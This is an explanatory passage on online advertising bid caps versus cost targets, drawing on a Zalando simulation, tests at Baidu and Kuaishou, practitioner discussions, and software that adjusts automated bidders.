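Hopkins recommends a bid cap of at most 10% of the daily budget, so that the campaign can afford at least ten clicks a day. This rule helps the ads keep running but doesn't ensure that they make a profit. With a $120 daily budget, it allows bids of up to $12 per click, which works out to as much as $300 per conversion if 4% of clicks convert.

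### What a strict cap costs

Katti, Gonçalves and Iakovlev (2024), in *Cost-Control in Display Advertising*, measured what advertisers at the online retailer Zalando lose under a strict cap. They simulated roughly a thousand campaigns bidding on about ten million real ad opportunities. Advertisers set a target cost per view and paid for each ad view, but they valued views according to the chance of a click.

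One bidder never bid more than the target for any view, while the others could pay more for a promising view as long as their average cost stayed within the target. Katti and colleagues counted a campaign as missing its target when its average cost was more than 5% over, and measured the advertiser's gain as the value of its clicks minus their cost.

| Bidder | Campaigns that missed | Gain compared with the strict cap |
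|---|---|---|
| Strict cap at the target | 0% | – |
| Standard bid formula | 8.2% | 22% higher |
| Adjusted formula, β = 0.8 | 4.1% | 23% higher |
| Adjusted formula, β = 0.5 | 5.1% | 26% higher |
| Adjusted formula, β = 0 | 5.5% | 12% higher |

The strict cap can't be exceeded here, because nobody pays more than their bid and the software can check each bid before submitting it. For an AI agent, a limit on each action would have the same advantage over a limit on an average, but like a cost target, it wouldn't limit the total.

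The strict cap probably loses so much value because views differ in how likely they are to get a click. A view with three times the usual chance is worth a higher bid, but the bidder can't go above the target to win it. The example with the 6% click has the same problem.

The adjusted formula addresses a weakness in the standard one. When the only binding limit is the cost target T and each view is worth more than T, the standard bid never falls below T. If rivals bid almost as much, every new view costs about T or more, so the bidder can't bring down an average that is already too high. Katti and colleagues replace T with βT in the bid formula, but still compare the actual cost with the true T when they update the shadow price. With a $10 target and a β of 0.8, the bid can fall as low as $8, and it stops falling once the average is back at $10. They have no proof that this is the best correction,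 and they advise tuning β to each market.

The 22% measures only the loss from capping bids at the desired average. In the four-block example, that cap would be $10 and would buy only A and B. Katti and colleagues didn't test a cap set at what a view is worth. Their simulation also generates clicks from the predicted chances, so it leaves out the prediction errors that worry many advertisers.

### Manual bids and thin conversion data

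Advertisers with few conversions often say that an autobidder has too little data to learn from. In a 2024 discussion published by Karooya, Hopkins preferred Maximize clicks with a bid cap until a campaign had enough conversions. The test at Kuaishou supports this concern, since the new bidder did worse than the old one in campaigns with fewer than three conversions a day.

But the older bidder was automated too, and a person setting bids by hand also needs data. If 500 clicks brought 20 conversions, the measured rate is 4%, but chance makes it uncertain by about 0.9 percentage points either way. An advertiser willing to pay $12 per conversion can't tell whether to bid 37 cents or 59 cents per click. Hopkins found that manual bidding, like every other strategy, did better in accounts with more than 50 conversions in 30 days. Overall, manual bidding had the third-highest ROAS but was weak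 on CPA and conversion rate.

These are comparisons between different accounts, and good experiments comparing manual with automated bidding are scarce. *AiAds* (2019) describes one at the Chinese search engine Baidu, where 670 advertisers switched from keyword bids to an automated system with a target CPA. Compared with manual optimization, the system brought over 56% more conversions and over 47% more revenue for Baidu. If both increases come from the same advertisers, the average cost per conversion fell by about 6%, and the extra conversions cost less than the old average. The system also created ads automatically, so the effect of the bidding can't be separated from the effect of the ads. The advertisers averaged more than 500 conversions a day each, so the result is weak evidence about small campaigns.

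Visionary Marketing reports that automated bidding won 71% of 312 tests after 60 days, while manual bidding won more often in the first 14 days. The error in its spending figures is a reason to be cautious about these results too.

### Distrust of the platform

Saskin Gales's podcast episode *Smart Bidding Skepticism* opens with a question from a listener who worries that automated bidding will inflate click prices and give Google full control, and who asks whether to use bid limits or stay with manual bids. A travel search company raised a similar concern with the CMA, pointing out that Google sets both the auction rules and many of the bids. The regulator had no evidence that Facebook used its bidding software to inflate prices, but noted that this would be hard to verify.

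A cap only partly addresses this concern, because a platform could still raise prices up to the cap. For this reason, Mehta and Perlroth's argument favors a cost target over a cap. Advertisers can get some of both protections by using a target and a cap together, as one practitioner in the Karooya discussion does.

Caps per click are more useful when an advertiser distrusts the reported conversions. Suppose Google counts 36 conversions for $360, but the shop's records show that the ads brought in only 27 sales. Each real sale cost $13.33, although the campaign appears to meet its $10 target. A 48-cent limit per click would hold despite this error, because Google records the price of each click. But it wouldn't keep the cost per real sale at $10. To do that, the advertiser has to correct the conversion data or lower the target to $7.50.

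### Fixed cash after August 2026

Since Google's August 2026 change, an advertiser with a fixed $120 budget and a $10 target may get 12 conversions instead of 20. A bid cap might restore the 20. In the earlier illustration, where the autobidder bids $20 per expected conversion but enters only some of the auctions, a $10 cap would limit it to blocks A and B, which together cost $120, the whole budget.

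The cap now has to be lower than what a conversion is worth. With a $15 cap, the autobidder could also win block C. The three blocks cost $240, twice the budget, so the advertiser would get 15 conversions. Finding the right cap therefore requires some knowledge of prices, and nobody outside Google can be sure how the real autobidder would respond. Google advises against adding bid limits solely because of the change, warning that they can make performance fluctuate.

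A cap set too low also leaves money unspent. Meta warns that a bid cap or cost cap may keep a campaign from spending its full budget, and that a ROAS goal set too high can do the same.

### Software that adjusts the autobidder

Outside software can impose limits that the platforms don't offer. It can read the advertiser's own sales records, then change the target or budget, or pause the campaign. For the shop with 27 sales, it could automatically lower the target to $7.50. Vallaeys, who sells such software, wants the platform to keep setting individual bids. The advertiser's rules would raise budgets when good sales grow and tighten targets when the last conversions become too expensive.

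Some advertisers go further and take back control of their bids. In a case study for Optmyzr, the agency Anicca tested Google's automated target-ROAS bidding for an energy broker. The bidding missed its target and raised click prices, and rivals reacted in ways that hurt the broker's other campaigns. Anicca switched to bids that Optmyzr's rules suggested and a person approved. This is a single example, chosen by the company that sells the tool.

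There is less evidence for rules that pause individual ads. Many agencies use "stop-loss" rules that turn off an ad when its cost gets too high, but Common Thread Collective found that these made no measurable difference to an account's results. The agency thinks Meta already limits spending on costly ads by shifting budget between ads. Such rules can also pause good ads by chance. For example, a rule that pauses any ad with no conversions after $30 of spending would stop about one in 20 ads whose true average is $10 per conversion.
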